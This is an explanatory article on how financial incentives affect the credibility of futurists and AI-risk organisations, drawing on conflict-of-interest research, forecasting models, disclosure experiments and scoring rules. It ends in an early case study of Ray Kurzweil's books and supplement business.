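# Financial incentives and the credibility of futurists and AI-risk organisations

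## How predictions earn money, and what a conflict of interest is

A futurist makes long-range predictions about technology and society for the public. Some futurists sell books and lectures, some manage investments, and some work for charities that warn of danger from artificial intelligence (AI). Their predictions influence where people put their savings, which treatments they buy and which causes they give to, often decades before anyone can know whether the predictions were right. Many futurists also earn more when an audience believes them. Critics have cited this as a reason to distrust people who promise abundance, people who warn of catastrophe and people who dismiss both predictions. Whether it is a good reason depends on how the money reaches them.

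Few people are paid to work as futurists, and most of their work is not prediction in the everyday sense. In a 2009 profile for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Mullins put the number of professional futurists in the United States at 500 to 1,000, based on anecdotal evidence, with most at consulting firms that work for companies, government agencies and nonprofits. Christopher Kent, the futurist profiled, called prediction "the P-word" and said that futurists do not predict but lay out several possible outcomes so that a client can plan for each. A client can buy a range of scenarios without believing any one of them. Arguments about credibility mostly concern people who instead publicly predict a specific outcome, often with a date.

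### Where the money comes from

The simplest way to earn money from predictions is to sell them as books, newsletters, courses or talks. Five of the nine lecturers on the booking agency Executive Speakers' list *Future Trends* ask for $20,000 to $30,000 per appearance, and the most expensive asks for $50,000 to $100,000. Fame raises a speaker's fee, and being cautious does little to make someone famous. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied the accuracy of political experts, said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that for people who want to be famous, "the right strategy is to be strident". Colvin (2006), in *Ditch the 'Experts'*, summarised Tetlock's results as "More famous = less accurate."

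A prediction can also make some other product attractive. People who think that medicine will soon defeat ageing have a new reason to stay healthy until it does, and many businesses sell services to help them. Aging-US's *Longevity Clinics* (2025) describes private centres that combine genetic sequencing, full-body imaging and blood tests with a personal programme for slowing biological ageing. Choi (2026), in *Longevity Medicine*, gave prices of $5,000 to $12,000 and reported that such clinics are spreading into academic medical centres. Palmer (2026), in *From $79 NAD+ Shots to $21,500 Memberships*, listed prices from $79 for an injection of NAD+, a molecule that cells use in turning food into energy, to $21,500 for an annual membership. But Bozrova (2026), in *From snake oil to biohacking*, reported that researchers cannot yet say with any confidence whether medicine can make people live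 much longer.

Not every such sale depends on a bold forecast, though, and a supplement company can do well from customers who know nothing about futurists' predictions. Sherman (2026) writes in *Beyond the buzz*, a trade-press article on supplements, that the general public cares more about spending more years in good health than about stopping or reversing ageing, and that brands need credible evidence to sustain specific claims and higher prices.

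An investor who expects AI to spread quickly can buy shares in chip makers, or raise a fund to buy them with other people's money, usually for a yearly fee plus part of any profit. Employees may have a similar stake. Frontier AI companies (those that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) pay many of their staff partly in equity, which is an ownership share in the company. The equity vests over several years, meaning that employees come to own it bit by bit. An engineer waiting for equity to vest can therefore gain or lose money as expectations of AI change.

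Gifts and grants pay for much of the work on existential risk (x-risk), meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Many of the donors and staff in this field come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The organisations do different jobs, and one organisation may do several. An advocacy charity tries to persuade the public or governments that a danger is real and that they should act on it. A funder, often a foundation funded by one family's fortune, decides which charities and researchers get money. A forecaster publishes predictions with dates or probabilities. An evaluator tests AI models and reports what they can do and what harm might follow.

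### Gain from belief and gain from accuracy

A prediction can earn two kinds of income. *Gain from belief* is income that rises when an audience accepts the prediction, whether or not it comes true. *Gain from accuracy* is income that rises only if the prediction comes true. Royalties, lecture fees, supplement sales and donations are gains from belief, because the customer or donor pays now and can't reclaim the money if the prediction fails. A bet is the clearest example of gain from accuracy.

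Shareholders can profit from a prediction of growth because it comes true or because other people believe it. If a company grows as its investors expected, its profits eventually support the share price. But the price also rises when more people come to expect growth, and a holder who sells at that point keeps the money even if the growth never arrives. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, make the same complaint about stock options, which reward managers for raising the share price in the short term at the expense of the company's long-term health. They also repeat a common defence, that the analyst would never recommend a share without owning it. This is a decent argument if the analyst has to hold the share for ten years, but a poor one if the analyst can sell it next week to the people who took the advice.

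Forecasters may gain very little from accuracy when the predicted date is far off. Suppose that at the end of 2026 an author privately gives some transformation of the world a 20 percent chance of happening by the end of 2045. A book that reports this figure would sell 20,000 copies, and one that calls the transformation certain would sell 100,000. At $3 a copy, claiming certainty would earn the author an extra $240,000 within a few years. Suppose too that a conspicuous failure would lose the author $400,000 in work once the date has passed. The author thinks that loss 80 percent likely, but it is nineteen years away, so at 5 percent interest the expected loss is only about $127,000 in today's money, well below the extra earnings from the bolder book.

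If the predicted date is instead the end of 2027 and everything else stays the same, the expected loss is worth about $305,000 today. That is more than the extra royalties, so the modest book is more profitable. With the 2045 date, the author will probably lose even less than calculated here, because by then they may have retired, died or published newer predictions that readers remember instead.

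Nobody can collect on a correct prediction of human extinction, so a person who warns of it can gain from being believed and lose from being visibly wrong, but cannot gain from being right. Readers therefore mostly lack one ordinary reassurance, that someone has staked money on the prediction, though its absence is not evidence for or against the warning.

It would be a mistake to think that gain from accuracy always produces honest numbers. Laster, Bennett and Geoum, in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, modelled economists whose employers care about two things: a small error, and the publicity that comes from having been right when rivals were wrong. In the model, a forecaster who predicts the value *x* for next year's growth expects to earn

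*w* − *s*(*μ* − *x*)² + *bP* · *f*(*x*)/*n*(*x*)

Here *w* is a base wage, *μ* is the mean of the outcomes that everyone thinks possible, *f*(*x*) is the probability of *x*, and *n*(*x*) is the number of forecasters who predict *x*. *P* is the value of the publicity, which everyone who got the answer right shares. The weights *s* and *b* are how much the employer cares about error and publicity, respectively.

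If *b* is zero, only error counts and everyone predicts *μ*. If *s* is zero, only publicity counts, and forecasters spread out until the share predicting each figure matches its probability. Suppose twenty economists all agree that growth has a one-half chance of being 2 percent and a one-quarter chance each of being 1 or 3 percent. All twenty predict 2 when only error counts, but when only publicity counts, ten predict 2, five predict 1 and five predict 3. Each then expects one-twentieth of the prize and would expect less after switching. Half of them have published a figure they think is less likely than 2 percent, so newspaper readers see disagreement even though all twenty hold the same view.

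Twenty years of forecasts from *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a newsletter that surveys professional economists, are consistent with the idea that forecasters make bolder predictions when they gain more from publicity. Forecasters at banks and industrial corporations stayed closest to the average forecast. Independent forecasters, who stand to gain most from publicity, strayed furthest from it, even though the average was more accurate than virtually every individual. The same pattern could also arise if bold people tend to set up on their own. Laster and colleagues add that the business press has good reason to celebrate the most accurate forecaster and leave the worst performers alone. A futurist writing about 2045 has the same motive to stand out, but the prediction can't be checked until then, whereas these economists' forecasts could be checked within about a year.

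### What counts as a conflict of interest

Medicine has the longest history of work on experts who earn money from what they judge, because drug companies pay many of the doctors who prescribe and test their drugs. A widely used definition comes from *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009), by a US expert committee at the Institute of Medicine. In the chapter "Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest", the committee says that professionals have a conflict of interest when their situation makes it possible that a secondary interest will have too much influence on how they judge or act on a primary one.

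The primary interest is whatever the professional role exists to serve. For doctors and medical researchers, that means the welfare of patients, sound research and good teaching. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Most of these are respectable, and they become a problem only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate; the committee did not think money more corrupting than ambition. For futurists, the primary interest would be to tell an audience what the evidence supports, and the book advance or the fund's fee would be secondary.

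*Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* explains that conflicts matter where other people rely on someone's expert judgement. An investor who simply buys chip shares has an interest, which becomes a conflict if they then publish forecasts for the public to act on.

The definition is based on risk, so a conflict exists whether or not the money has influenced anybody. The committee calls the finding of a conflict "a judgment about the situation", not about the professional's character. People with conflicts often protest that they would never let money sway them, but the committee considers this irrelevant. Outsiders can rarely work out a person's motives, and a rule about circumstances avoids the slow, intrusive inquiry that a serious attempt would require.

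A better objection is that critics should ignore the finances and judge the work. Readers should check the work where they can. But the committee points out that most people who depend on an expert's decision cannot assess it, and that those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. Both problems are greater for a forecast about 2045 than for a doctor's prescription.

Conflicts also come in degrees. The risk of undue influence grows with the size of the financial interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the expert's freedom of judgement. The possible harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and whether the expert answers to anyone. By these measures, a popular futurist can have a more serious conflict than a doctor who accepts lunch from a drug company. A long-range forecast is nearly all judgement, it may reach millions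 of people, and no licensing board reviews it. One of the committee's examples of a strong financial interest is equity in a small biotechnology company, which may soar or become worthless on the result of a clinical trial, whereas a futurist may never see a long-range forecast tested.

### Three routes from money to a biased forecast

A conflict of interest does not show that a forecast is biased. If the forecast is biased, money may have caused the bias through deliberate exaggeration, motivated reasoning or selection, and only deliberate exaggeration is dishonest.

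The hypothetical author who believed the chance was 20 percent but wrote "certain" was exaggerating deliberately. People usually mean this kind of exaggeration when they call a forecaster a fraud or a salesman. It is hard to prove, because doing so requires evidence of what the forecaster privately thought.

Motivated reasoning means favouring the conclusion one wants when weighing evidence, usually without noticing. Moore and colleagues think this is far more common among professionals than conscious corruption. Their main case is the auditor, who must give an independent opinion on a company's accounts while being paid by that company. They argue that pressures to slant a conclusion build up gradually, a process they call moral seduction, and that most professionals are unaware of them. In the experiments in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*,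 participants likewise seemed to believe their own biased assessments. So although a forecaster's evident sincerity is good evidence against lying, it is rather weak evidence against bias.

Self-deception and deliberate slanting can look identical from outside. Laster and colleagues describe a 1990 study in which the economist Takatoshi Ito found that exchange-rate forecasters tended to predict whatever would benefit their employers. Ito called these forecasts "wishful expectations" and left open whether the forecasters were fooling themselves or trying to please their employers.

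A selection effect can occur without anyone changing their mind. Money or attention goes to people who already hold a view, and they become more numerous or more audible. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (online 2022), by the philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, uses the history of medicine and a formal model to argue that industry funding can bias a whole research community without corrupting any individual researcher. The bias requires only that researchers use different methods and that the system rewards success. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues see the same process in research on social media and AI, where a company funds earnest scientists whose approach happens to suit it and does not interfere with their work, and the grants lead to publications, promotion and prestige.

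A made-up example shows how much funding can shift a field's average prediction without anyone lying or changing their estimate. Twenty researchers study some catastrophe. Ten put its probability at 2 percent and ten at 20 percent, so the average is 11 percent. A worried funder supports eight of the pessimists and two of the optimists, and the rest leave for other work. The average among those who remain is 16.4 percent. If a company with a product to protect had instead supported eight optimists and two pessimists, the average would be 5.6 percent.

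Bak-Coleman and colleagues write about technology companies, but a foundation that fears extinction can produce the same selection effect as easily as a firm that fears regulation. Selection doesn't always mislead, however. The Institute of Medicine committee noted that company-sponsored drug trials favour the company's product more often than other trials do. One innocent explanation, it said, is that companies pay only for trials they expect to succeed, so a funder with good judgement would produce the same pattern. Holman and Bruner conclude that even independent funding, without further restrictions, can make the bias worse.

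## How much to discount a forecast when its author gains from belief

A reader who learns that a futurist profits from a prediction knows there is a conflict of interest, but not how much less to believe the prediction. A motive for making a claim doesn't make the claim false, and logic textbooks call rejecting a claim because of its author's motive a circumstantial *ad hominem*, an argument against the person. Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, reports that they usually define it as alleging "some self-interested motive or dogmatic bias" behind an opponent's position, and class it as a fallacy of relevance. Hitchcock disputes that this is a distinct fallacy, and some philosophers who study everyday argument think pointing out an interest is often quite reasonable.

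### When it is fair to mention the money

In *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, Krabbe and Walton (1993) discuss an imaginary argument in which Wilma says that reports exaggerate the problem of acid rain and that the cost of action is prohibitive. Bob replies that she is on the board of a coal company, so nobody should take her argument at face value. Krabbe and Walton think Bob makes a good point if Wilma hadn't disclosed her seat on the board. His remark shifts a burden onto her, which she can meet, for instance, by citing an investigation by an independent agency. Bob goes wrong only if he treats his remark as settling the matter. Krabbe and Walton warn that this is an easy mistake, because an accusation of bias is so effective that people overestimate its weight.

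Even if Wilma had called acid rain a serious problem, Bob could have accused her of hypocrisy for helping to run a company that contributes to it. Executives at AI companies are in a similar position, since critics can call their warnings advertising and their reassurances salesmanship. A critic who would have objected to either statement has learned nothing from the one the executive made. To use an executive's financial interest as evidence, the critic has to say whether it makes a warning or a reassurance more likely.

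In *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, Walton (2010) lists questions for testing the charge that a speaker does not practise what they preach. Two of them apply equally well to financial incentives: whether the argument depends on the speaker's credibility, and whether the critic concludes only that this credibility is in doubt or that the claim is false. In one example, a parent who smokes tells a child not to. The child can fairly question the parent's sincerity, but any evidence the parent produces of lung damage from smoking is as good as it would be from anyone else.

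If a forecaster predicts that some technology will arrive by 2045 and gives no evidence, the value of the prediction depends on who the forecaster is. Readers can check a graph of computer prices for themselves if its source is published, whoever drew it. Most forecasts combine unsupported predictions with data that can be checked. A financial interest can still affect the graph, because the forecaster chose which prices to show and where to start the line, so checking the data includes looking for what the forecaster left out.

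### The arithmetic of a discount

How much a forecast should change a reader's mind depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely someone is to make the forecast if it is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader gives an event a 20 percent chance before hearing any forecast, which is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. When someone predicts the event, the reader multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, then divides the new odds by one plus the new odds to get the new probability.

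Suppose a reader thinks an event has a 20 percent chance of happening. A disinterested expert would predict it 90 percent of the time if it is going to happen and 30 percent of the time if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so this expert's prediction raises the reader's odds from 0.25 to 0.75, which is a probability of 43 percent. An expert who sells books about the event might predict it 95 percent of the time if it is going to happen and 80 percent of the time if it isn't. That ratio is only about 1.2, so the same prediction raises the reader's probability from 20 percent to 23 percent.

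A forecast that goes against its author's interest can be much stronger evidence. Suppose a third expert will lose business if people expect the event. This expert would predict it only 60 percent of the time if it were coming, and 5 percent of the time if it weren't. The prediction is therefore 12 times as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't, and the reader should now think the event 75 percent likely.

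| Who predicts the event | How often, if it will happen | How often, if it won't | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert | 90% | 30% | 3 | 43% |
| Expert who gains from belief | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 23% |
| Expert who loses from belief | 60% | 5% | 12 | 75% |
| Someone who always predicts it | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |

People get the last row wrong most often. If someone would predict the event whatever the evidence, their prediction isn't evidence either way, and the reader's estimate returns to the original 20 percent. A critic who catches a futurist selling something may wrongly conclude that the predicted future isn't coming. That would follow only if the futurist were more likely to predict the event when it was *not* coming, and a wish to sell books doesn't have that effect.

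A weak case from a well-funded advocate can reasonably make the reader more doubtful than before. A company that has spent years looking for evidence and offers only an anecdote would probably have found something better if it existed.

All these percentages are invented, and the result is most sensitive to how often the interested expert would predict the event when it isn't going to happen. If fear of embarrassment cut that figure from 80 percent to 50, the ratio would be 1.9 and the reader's final estimate would be 32 percent instead of 23.

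Even honest testimony can be weak evidence if the speaker was selected for their view. Suppose a conference organiser wants a speaker who will predict the event, and can choose from ten disinterested experts like those in the first row, who form their views independently. At least one of them will almost certainly predict the event if it is coming, but there is still a 97 percent chance that at least one will if it isn't. Although the speaker is honest and has no financial interest, an audience that knows how the organiser chose should raise its estimate of the event's probability only from 20 percent to about 20.5 percent.

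Agreement among experts with a stake in a forecast can be evidence for it if they reached their views independently. Ten independent predictions, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would raise the reader's probability to about 58 percent. If all ten experts got the idea from the same bestseller, their predictions count as roughly one, and the probability should stay near 23 percent.

### What sponsorship does to research

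Long-range forecasting has too few comparable cases to replace these guesses with measurements. Medicine has thousands, because most reports of clinical trials name their funders. The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. It combines 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021), those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

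Manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Only four papers covered harms, which is too few to say much about them.

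Cochrane found no difference between the sponsored studies and others on most of the methods that reviewers check, and the sponsored studies more often had adequate blinding (keeping participants or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment). Lundh and colleagues concluded that standard checks for bias miss whatever favours the sponsor. They also found that sponsored studies less often reached conclusions that agreed with their own results than other studies did. A reader of forecasts can apply that finding by comparing an author's headline with the numbers further down.

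Industry-sponsored trials still tend to favour their sponsors. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry sponsorship. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded by industry alone and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to bias, since companies may be good at picking products that work.

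Drug trials leave much less room for judgement than forecasts do. A trial has patients, a control group and a recorded outcome, yet sponsored trials still produce more favourable results. A forecaster choosing a date for the end of ageing has none of these constraints. Money probably has at least as much influence on such forecasts, although we can't estimate the difference from the medical figures.

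### Paying people to be accurate

Paying people to be accurate might correct a bias that money causes. The 2010 experiments by Moore and colleagues, which the previous section cited for the sincerity of biased judges, tested this. They began with 139 professional auditors, who read five difficult accounting cases. Half imagined that the company in question had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The company's auditors approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the investor's auditors. The difference is modest, but the auditors only imagined being hired, and the title of their consent form, "Auditor independence and bias", revealed the subject of the study.

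In the second experiment, 112 people took part in groups of four: a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, each with an adviser. After advising their clients, the advisers privately told the experimenters what they thought the company was worth. A panel of accounting and finance professors had valued it at $14 million, and advisers earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of that. Sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers estimated $9.8 million. When asked how much their role had influenced their estimates, sellers' advisers admitted to an average of $0.89 million and buyers' advisers to $0.13 million, together only about an eighth of the gap.

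The experimenters also varied how the advisers earned their main fee. Some received a fixed sum, some a share of their client's gains, and some whatever future business the client chose to give them. These arrangements made no significant difference to the private valuations, but with only 56 advisers spread over six combinations of role and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The results do show that people can become biased simply by taking a side. An unpaid campaigner, or a researcher on a fixed salary at a charity with a cause, could be biased in the same way.

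In a third experiment, again with 112 people, every adviser's fee was fixed at $9 and the bias still appeared. Advisers could also bet that their private valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure. Fifty-seven percent of the advisers took the bet, but only 25 percent were close enough to win.

### What disclosure does

The most common remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it, so that the audience can make allowances. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argued in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can make matters worse. In their main experiment, which Cain's dissertation of the same name describes in detail, some of the 147 students estimated the contents of jars of coins after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Others examined the jars closely and advised the estimators.

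The experimenters paid every estimator for accuracy. They paid one group of advisers when their estimators were accurate, and two other groups when their estimators guessed too high. In one of those two groups, a note under the advice told the estimator how the adviser earned money.

The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested $16.48, those with an undisclosed conflict $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict $24.16. Estimators who were told of the conflict discounted the advice by about $4 more than estimators whose advisers had no conflict. But the advice they received was almost $8 higher, so they corrected for only about half of the difference. Their average error was $6.69, compared with $5.14 when the conflict was undisclosed.

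Cain suggests that advisers exaggerate further to make up for the discount they expect. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect Cain calls moral licensing.

The coin jars were an imperfect test because students tended to undervalue them. Inflated advice was therefore sometimes closer to the truth, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it could end up further away. To address this, Cain ran a second study in which 261 people advised on or estimated the sale prices of four houses, which averaged about $190,000. Each pair stayed together for four rounds, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000. Those with a conflict suggested $236,137 if they didn't disclose it and $255,394 if they did.

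Knowing about an attempt at manipulation may not be enough to resist it. In another experiment in Cain's dissertation, 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Their answers followed the suggestion, and warning them that its source wanted a high or low answer made no significant difference. Similarly, someone who reads that a transformation will arrive in 2045, and discounts the claim because its author is selling a book, may still start from 2045 and adjust too little.

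Disclosure looks more useful when advisers can refuse the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, asked advisers to help strangers estimate the number of filled dots in a large grid. When advisers could not avoid a conflict of interest, disclosure backfired again. Their advice was 92 dots too high on average with disclosure and 29 too high without it. In a second experiment, advisers could choose between a payment for accuracy and a larger one for a high estimate. Without disclosure, 63 percent took the conflicted payment, but only 33 percent did when they had to disclose it. With disclosure, the average exaggeration also fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of people who estimated correctly rose from 14 percent to 35.

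A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, found the same effect. Without disclosure, 39 percent of advisers accepted a payment that gave them a conflict of interest, compared with 16 percent when disclosure was compulsory. When disclosure was voluntary, 23 percent accepted it, but the experimenters told the person being advised whenever an adviser chose not to disclose, a notice that readers of a book or newsletter seldom get.

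Other experiments give mixed results. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy repeated the coin-jar task with clients who could rate their advisers. Concern for reputation curbed self-serving advice, but only without disclosure. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah (2019) found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers thought the norm was to put clients first, but increased it when they thought the norm was to look after themselves. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) object that many of the encouraging experiments make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. They think disclosed conflicts are still dangerous in fields such as medicine, where much bias is unintentional.

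None of these experiments tested predictions decades ahead. The advisers were mostly strangers playing for a few dollars, each advising one listener on a question whose answer the experimenters already knew. A well-known futurist has a reputation to protect and rivals who can reply in public, both of which should restrain exaggeration. But the futurist may have defended the same view for thirty years, rather than for an hour in a laboratory, and will wait a long time to learn whether it was right. The experiments are therefore a better guide to how forecasts can be distorted than to the size of the distortion, and the coin-jar result does not justify discounting every paid forecast by a third.

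There is some reason to treat a futurist's disclosure as information about a conflict of interest, not as a remedy for it. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, likewise argues for moving from revealing conflicts to resolving them, with help from outside parties.

### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to each person and organisation in the cases that follow:

1. Who pays, and for what?
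2. Does the income follow belief or accuracy?
3. Which way does the interest push the forecast?
4. What has the forecaster given up?
5. What outside checks exist, and what is the forecaster's record?

Readers who consider who pays a forecaster should also consider the role that comes with the money. A speaker's fee buys an hour on a stage, but a salary from an advocacy charity also puts the employee on one side of an argument. In the experiments by Moore and colleagues, being on one side was enough to bias advisers even when their fee was fixed. It also matters whether most of the income comes from one source. A charity with one large donor may find it hard to publish something the donor dislikes, whereas a newsletter writer can lose any single subscriber without much trouble.

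Whether forecasters are paid for being believed or for being right often depends on timing. A fund manager has more to lose from a wrong prediction than an author does, but only if the money stays invested long enough for the error to show.

It is sometimes hard to establish which way an interest biases a forecast, so the direction shouldn't be assumed. A charity may attract more donations by sounding alarmed but have a better chance of influencing a government by sounding moderate. If the two incentives cancel out, its forecast needs little discount. A forecast that goes against the forecaster's interest, such as a chip investor's prediction of a slump, deserves extra weight.

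A financial sacrifice adds to a forecaster's credibility only if it exceeds the money it brings in. Someone who resigns from a well-paid job to issue a warning, and then earns twice as much from lectures about resigning, has not spoken against their financial interest. Some people who left AI companies gave up or risked equity, which is harder to explain as marketing. Even a large sacrifice is mainly evidence that people believe their own warnings, which may still be wrong.

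### Why bets and scores help

Checks on accuracy work best when the terms are set in advance. A forecaster who says that AI will "transform medicine" by 2030 can claim success almost whatever happens. To be scored, a forecast needs a probability, a date and a description of the event clear enough for a stranger to tell whether it happened.

A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Take again the author who privately believes that a transformation has a 20 percent chance. If the author publishes a probability *q*, the expected score is

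0.2(1 − *q*)² + 0.8*q*²

Claiming certainty (*q* = 1) gives an expected Brier score of 0.8, where lower is better. Publishing the honest 20 percent gives 0.16, and no other figure does better. The score therefore penalises the exaggeration that book sales rewarded. This discourages exaggeration only if forecasters care about their own score. If all the rewards go to whoever comes first, they again have a reason to make forecasts that differ from everyone else's, like the economists in the model by Laster and colleagues.

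Accuracy scores are only reliable over many forecasts. An event with a 20 percent chance still happens one time in five, so a single result can make a forecaster look better or worse than they are. A futurist whose predictions all concern 2045 can build a record by also forecasting the next year or two. Accuracy over two years doesn't guarantee accuracy over twenty, but repeated failure to predict the steps that should lead to the 2045 outcomes would be a good reason to doubt the long-range predictions.

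Betting on a forecast can make exaggeration cost the forecaster money. Someone who claims to be 90 percent sure of an event but refuses an even-money bet on it is turning down, by their own estimate, an expected profit of $80 on every $100 staked. One refusal is weak evidence of exaggeration, because the forecaster may dislike gambling or doubt that the other side will pay. To discourage exaggeration, a bet must also be large compared with what the forecaster earns from being believed, since an author with $240,000 in extra royalties can easily afford to lose $100.

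People can bet even on extinction if the sceptic pays first. Ignoring interest, someone who puts the chance of extinction by a certain date at 20 percent should be willing to take $100 now and promise to repay up to $125 if humanity is still here. A sceptic who puts the chance at 2 percent should accept any promised repayment above about $102, so they can agree on, say, $110. The pessimist gains by having the money while it can still be spent, and the sceptic has to trust the pessimist to repay.

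Bets are better at exposing deliberate exaggeration than at exposing motivated reasoning. A forecaster who knows their figure is too high will hesitate to bet on it, but one who has sincerely talked themselves into it will not. In the third experiment by Moore and colleagues, for example, more than half of the advisers bet on valuations that were mostly wrong. A long public record is better at catching sincere mistakes, because it shows a forecaster's errors whether or not they believed their forecasts.

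### Sceptics have interests too

People who dismiss dramatic forecasts can also gain from being believed. A columnist may have built an audience by debunking claims about technology, and a consultant may sell reassurance to firms that would rather not change. An AI company facing regulation has a reason to dismiss warnings of catastrophe as science fiction. Academics may have staked their reputations on the claim that current methods will fail.

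The same arithmetic applies to dismissals. Suppose a disinterested sceptic would dismiss the event 90 percent of the time if it isn't coming and 30 percent of the time if it is. The dismissal should lower a reader's probability for the event from 20 percent to about 8. If the sceptic has a stake in the answer and would dismiss the event 95 percent of the time if it isn't coming and 80 percent of the time if it is, the reader's probability should fall only to about 17 percent.

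"Nothing much will happen" is a forecast, and others can score it like any other, but sceptics often escape such scrutiny because it doesn't sound like one. A sceptic who gives each of fifty developments a 2 percent chance of happening in the next five years should expect about one of them to happen. If ten do, the sceptic's record is as bad as that of an enthusiast who called fifty developments nearly certain and saw only forty happen.

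## Ray Kurzweil: books, supplements and the date of the end of ageing

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor born in 1948, has predicted for more than twenty years that medicine will soon stop people from ageing. For part of that time he ran a company that sold supplements to people who hoped to live until then. Few futurists have sold a product that fits a forecast so closely or published so many predictions with specific dates that others can check.

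### Inventor, author and supplement seller

Kurzweil first made money from technology. He sold his first software company while a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Time credited him with "several fortunes" as an engineer and inventor. His products included a machine that reads print aloud to blind people and a synthesizer that could imitate a grand piano. He also founded businesses in speech recognition, medical simulation and financial investment, according to the interview collection *Mavericks of Medicine* (Brown, 2006).

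Kurzweil began forecasting as part of his work as an inventor. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) explains that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, and that he started collecting data on technology around 1980 to time his own. An inventor who misjudges when a component will become cheap enough loses money, so at this stage Kurzweil stood to gain financially from accurate forecasts.

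Kurzweil's books let him profit from belief in his predictions. He published *The Age of Intelligent Machines* in 1990, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999 and *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. The singularity is his name for a time in the mid-2040s when he expects people to merge with AI far more intelligent than they are. The books also made him a sought-after speaker. Gotham Artists' *Ray Kurzweil Speaker Profile* gives his fee as $75,000 to $100,000, at least two and a half times what most lecturers on Executive Speakers' list charge. He also co-founded Singularity University, which sells courses about the future.

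In 2012 Kurzweil became a director of engineering at Google. In *Breakfast with the Financial Times* (Daniel, 2015), Kurzweil says he had given Larry Page, Google's co-founder, an early copy of a book and asked him to invest in a company based on its ideas. Page, he says, offered to invest but persuaded him to do the work at Google instead. Kurzweil also became an adviser to Calico, a company Google set up to combat ageing. The Google job may well have paid him more than the book's royalties did, although neither figure is public.

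Kurzweil's health business grew out of his type 2 diabetes, which doctors diagnosed when he was 35. In 1993 he published a bestseller about the diet and supplements with which he says he overcame it. A few years later he met Terry Grossman, a physician with a longevity clinic in Denver, and went there for an evaluation. They wrote *Fantastic Voyage: Live Long Enough to Live Forever* (2004) and *Transcend: Nine Steps to Living Well Forever* (2009). Grossman's present clinic offers intravenous nutrients, ozone therapy and hormone replacement, according to the Lifespan Research Institute's directory entry *Grossman Wellness Center*.

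In 2004 the two men also founded Ray & Terry's Longevity Products, with Kurzweil as chief executive. The fullest description is in Digital Agency Network's *Massive Media Teams Up With Ray Kurzweil & Terry Grossman On TRANSCEND*, an undated promotional article about the design agency that later rebranded the firm. The firm sold hundreds of products. Customers could fill in a long health questionnaire on its website to get a recommendation for a personal daily packet of supplements, and they could subscribe to regular deliveries. The website was failing to attract and keep new customers, so the agency renamed the brand Transcend, after the second book.

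No sales figures for the firm appear to be public, and it is unclear whether or when it stopped trading. The firm may have earned Kurzweil a lot of money or almost none. The agency's account suggests that the firm did not sell many supplements despite his fame, but the agency had a reason to make the old brand sound as if it needed help.

### Why the pills need a date

Kurzweil and Grossman describe the route to a very long life as a series of bridges. The first is the diet, exercise, tests and supplements available now. The second is biotechnology that reprograms the body's genes and cells, and the third is robots the size of blood cells that repair the body from inside. Each bridge only has to keep a person alive until the next one opens. Kurzweil told Brown that supplements would not let anyone live for five hundred years, but would keep his generation in good shape for the ten or fifteen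 years until the second bridge.

This argument raises the value a customer should place on supplements, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a course of supplements raises a 60-year-old's chance of surviving another fifteen years from 80 percent to 82. If survivers can then expect ten more years, the supplements add about ten weeks of life on average. If medicine can by then give every survivor an extra century, they add another two years. A customer who sees only a 10 percent chance of that breakthrough arriving in time should still value the pills about twice as much as one who rules it out.

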